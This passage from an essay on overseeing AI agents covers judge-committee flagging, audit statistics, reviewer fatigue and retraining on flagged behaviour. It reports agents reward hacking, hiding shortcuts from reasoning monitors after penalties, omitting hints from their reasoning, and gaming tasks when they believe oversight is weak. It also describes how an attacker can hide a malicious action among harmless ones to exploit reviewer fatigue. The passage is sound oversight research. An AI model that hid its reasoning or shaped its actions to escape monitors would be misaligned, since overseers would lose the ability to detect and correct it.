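| Flagged | 80 | 9,999 | 10,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,901 | 989,921 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers find one unsafe action in every 126 flags. At five minutes per flag, the work takes about 840 hours, and 20 unsafe actions still get through. The signal is still strong, because reviewing the same total number of actions at random would find only one unsafe action. By the cost rule, reviewing all the flags is worthwhile if an unsafe action costs more than 126 times as much as a review, which is plausible for a deleted database but not for a badly worded email.

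A false-alarm rate of 1% is also optimistic. Liu's panel for mathematics problems, the best panel of language models described earlier, flagged about 11% of its correct answers. At that rate, the million actions would produce more than 100,000 false flags.

Reducing false alarms helps reviewers far more than raising recall does. If the committee flagged only 0.1% of acceptable actions, reviewers would have about 1,080 cases, and one in 13 or 14 would be unsafe. A second automatic check on the flagged cases could also reduce false alarms. If its error rates matched the committee's and its errors were independent, it would send reviewers 64 unsafe actions and about 100 acceptable ones, but the number of unsafe actions missed would rise from 20 to 36. Independent errors are unlikely if both checks rely on language models.

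### What random audits can measure

To find out what the committee misses, reviewers have to look at some unflagged actions. If a share p of these are unsafe, the chance that n random checks find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 checks that find nothing, as many as 0.1% of the 989,921 unflagged actions, or about 990, could still be unsafe. The committee's recall could then be as low as 80 out of 1,070, or 7.5%, rather than the true 80%. Only 20 of the unflagged actions are unsafe in this example, so the audit would find nothing 94% of the time. Ruling out 20 or more missed unsafe actions would take about 138,000 clean checks, nearly 14 times the number of flags.

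Audits are much better at measuring common errors than rare ones. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts. An audit of 300 such verdicts would find about 27 errors, enough to place the error rate between roughly 6% and 13%. An audit of this size can expose a mistake that the committee makes often, such as treating silence as consent, but it can't rule out catastrophic ones.

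Concentrating the checks where harm would be worst makes them more informative. If 20,000 of the unflagged actions are irreversible and all 3,000 checks go to those, an audit that finds no errors puts an upper bound of about 20 on the missed cases among the 20,000, but it provides no evidence about the other 970,000 unflagged actions.

Developers can measure recall more directly by planting unsafe actions and counting how many the committee flags. If it flags 80 out of 100, its recall on actions of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. But people can only plant the kinds of harm they have thought of, and the committee may do worse on others.

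All these figures assume that the auditors recognise every unsafe action they check. If they miss half, 3,000 clean checks are compatible with nearly 2,000 unsafe actions instead of 990. The actions to audit should also be selected after the agent has acted, so that it can't behave better when a check is coming.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can't judge the deletion from the agent's summary that it "removed old files". The evidence packet sent to the reviewer with a flagged case should include the exact command, the user's instructions, any approval and whether it still applied, and what was on the disk before and after. If judges disagreed about the case, the packet should also show what they disagreed about. Here that might be whether "old files" included backups, which a reviewer can settle faster than a general question about safety.

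*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of evidence to judge agents in more than 2,500 simulated interactions, which last 14.7 turns on average. In one example, a user asks for a summary of an internal sales report, then asks for individual customers' records, claims that a manager has approved this, and asks for the data to be sent outside the company. Whether the last request is acceptable depends on the earlier ones and on whether the approval was real. The researchers therefore check what the agent executed and what it had permission to do, and use language models to interpret the context. They ask a human when a judge's confidence is low, so a judge that is confidently wrong about the context would not trigger human review.

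People can miss errors even when the evidence is on the screen. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first study, participants could watch the agent's actions, read its log and intervene. When they asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Another participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

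The team then designed an interface that lists the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent has made. In the third study, participants found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old interface. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. These studies are small, but they suggest that a review interface should not be judged by speed or by how confident reviewers feel.

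The agent's written reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only a quarter of the time on average, according to the explainer *An AI's "thinking" text* (Naru News, 2026). The reasoning is still worth showing to reviewers. The same explainer describes a 2025 OpenAI study in which a monitor that saw only an agent's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

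### Letting the models settle their disagreement

Developers could send fewer disagreements to people by having the models discuss them first. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure for this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level questions that two models had answered differently, one of them correctly. In each round, both models identify the specific premise or step on which their arguments differ, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker language model reads the exchange and decides.

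The weaker model was right 62.1% of the time with this procedure, compared with 49.2% when the two models had to defend their original answers in a debate, 57.0% when it only read their separate arguments, and 19.6% without any help. Always choosing the answer of the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, but that requires knowing which model is stronger.

The discussion nearly always ended in agreement, and one of the weaker models, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Judging from the published accuracies, more than a third of those agreed answers were wrong. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. They assume that both models argue in good faith.

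For oversight, a false consensus is worse than the original disagreement because it removes the warning. Discussion between the models can still help identify the main point of disagreement, as long as the reviewer also sees their original answers and the case stays flagged after they agree.

### Fatigue and workload

Ten thousand flags also tire the reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people who receive repeated approval requests start to review them by reflex, while gradually losing the knowledge they need to spot a mistake. This can continue for a long time before a serious failure reveals it.

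Turan simulated the effect with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C cases and then gets worse. The chance of catching a dangerous action at the ℓ-th review is

r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

If C is 25, the reviewer catches 70% of dangerous actions at the 40th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the share of the 125 actions that the guard escalated.

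| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was never the safest choice, but this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. About two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work.

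Fatigue could also lower recall in the example of the million actions. On the same curve, with C at 25 and each reviewer handling 100 flags in one session, reviewers would catch an average of about 56% of the unsafe actions they reviewed. They would then stop about 44 of the 80 unsafe actions that the committee flagged, reducing the whole system's recall from 80% to 44%. Limiting sessions to 25 flags would avoid this loss but require four times as many sessions.

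An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% prevented the attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

The quality of the trigger also affects how much work reviewers have to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study, *READY*, that compared two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%, probably because the second system's signal ranked errors better.

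*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to detect and slow the decline. Managers can plant known errors among the cases to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate people between tasks, and have them re-examine past decisions. Reviewers can also practise doing the work without AI, and nobody should review output they would benefit from approving. Turan's three language-model personas, which stood in for human reviewers, agreed only moderately on which of the 125 actions were risky (kappa 0.52), so a planted error should be something any competent reviewer would reject.

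### Retraining on flagged behaviour

The comparison with the materials scientists' loop is weakest at the retraining step. If the reviewer decides that the agent should have asked before deleting the backups, the next step in that loop would be to add the case to the training data.

A DFT label gives the force that the potential should have predicted, and the potential can reduce its error on that configuration only by predicting a force closer to the label. A penalty marks the deletion as bad without specifying what the agent should have done, and the agent can avoid the penalty either by asking first or by deleting the backups in a way that the committee doesn't flag.

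A drop in flags after retraining can mean that the agent takes fewer harmful shortcuts or that the committee misses more of them. Suppose the agent takes 100 harmful shortcuts before retraining and the committee flags 80, and afterwards the committee flags only 20. The agent now takes 25 shortcuts if recall is still 80%, but it still takes 100 if recall has dropped to 20%.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accidental test of this problem at Google. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the run, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

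Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also reports that solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. A monitor that searched the reasoning for telltale words would have raised far fewer alarms while the problem grew. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same 26%, the number taken without any mention in the reasoning roughly quadrupled.

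This was a small run, separate from any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The 2025 OpenAI study that Naru News describes had a similar result. When the researchers penalised an agent's reasoning, it cheated less but did not stop, and mentions of cheating disappeared from its reasoning.

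Neither experiment penalised disagreement within a committee, but judges who read the reasoning would have lost the same evidence and might have agreed that a dishonest solution was fine. The lesson applies less directly to judges who see only executed actions. An agent can't hide a deletion from them by describing it differently, though it could still learn to choose actions they overlook.

A model may also learn when to expect a check. *why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to game tasks depends on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's ability. If a model is penalised only in situations that look supervised, training could improve its behaviour there without changing it elsewhere.

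A correct example is closer to a DFT label than a penalty is. Developers can train the agent on a version of the case in which it finds the backups, notices that the instruction is unclear and asks. But imitation can be superficial too, as when the model trained to weigh costs made up a figure for its own accuracy. If the judges disagreed because the rule was unclear, rewriting the rule may be better. When the danger is immediate, developers can also remove the agent's permission to delete backups, which works whatever the agent has learned.

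### Checks kept out of training

To tell whether retraining has removed a fault or hidden it, developers need a check that played no part in the training. They could use one committee's flags for retraining and keep a second committee, some planted cases and a random human audit for measurement. Suppose retraining cuts the first committee's flags on an agent's actions from 80 to 20, but the second committee's only from 60 to 55. The agent has probably learned to avoid the first committee's flags. If the second committee's flags fall to 15, the fault may be gone, or both committees may be failing to detect it. Human reviewers would have to examine the actions to find out.

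A check can influence training even when nobody uses it as a reward. If developers train 20 versions of a model and release the one with the fewest flags from the second committee, they select for a model that avoids those flags. The same happens more slowly if they keep adjusting training until the second committee's results look good. They can reduce this effect by replacing the check from time to time or limiting how often anyone sees its results.

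When a check is kept separate from training, developers can't train directly on the faults it finds. They can investigate the cause and build new training examples without using the original cases, but this takes longer. Measuring the effects of training more precisely could help. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for working out which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. Such a method might show whether the penalty made a retrained agent ask for permission more often or only made its deletions harder to notice.
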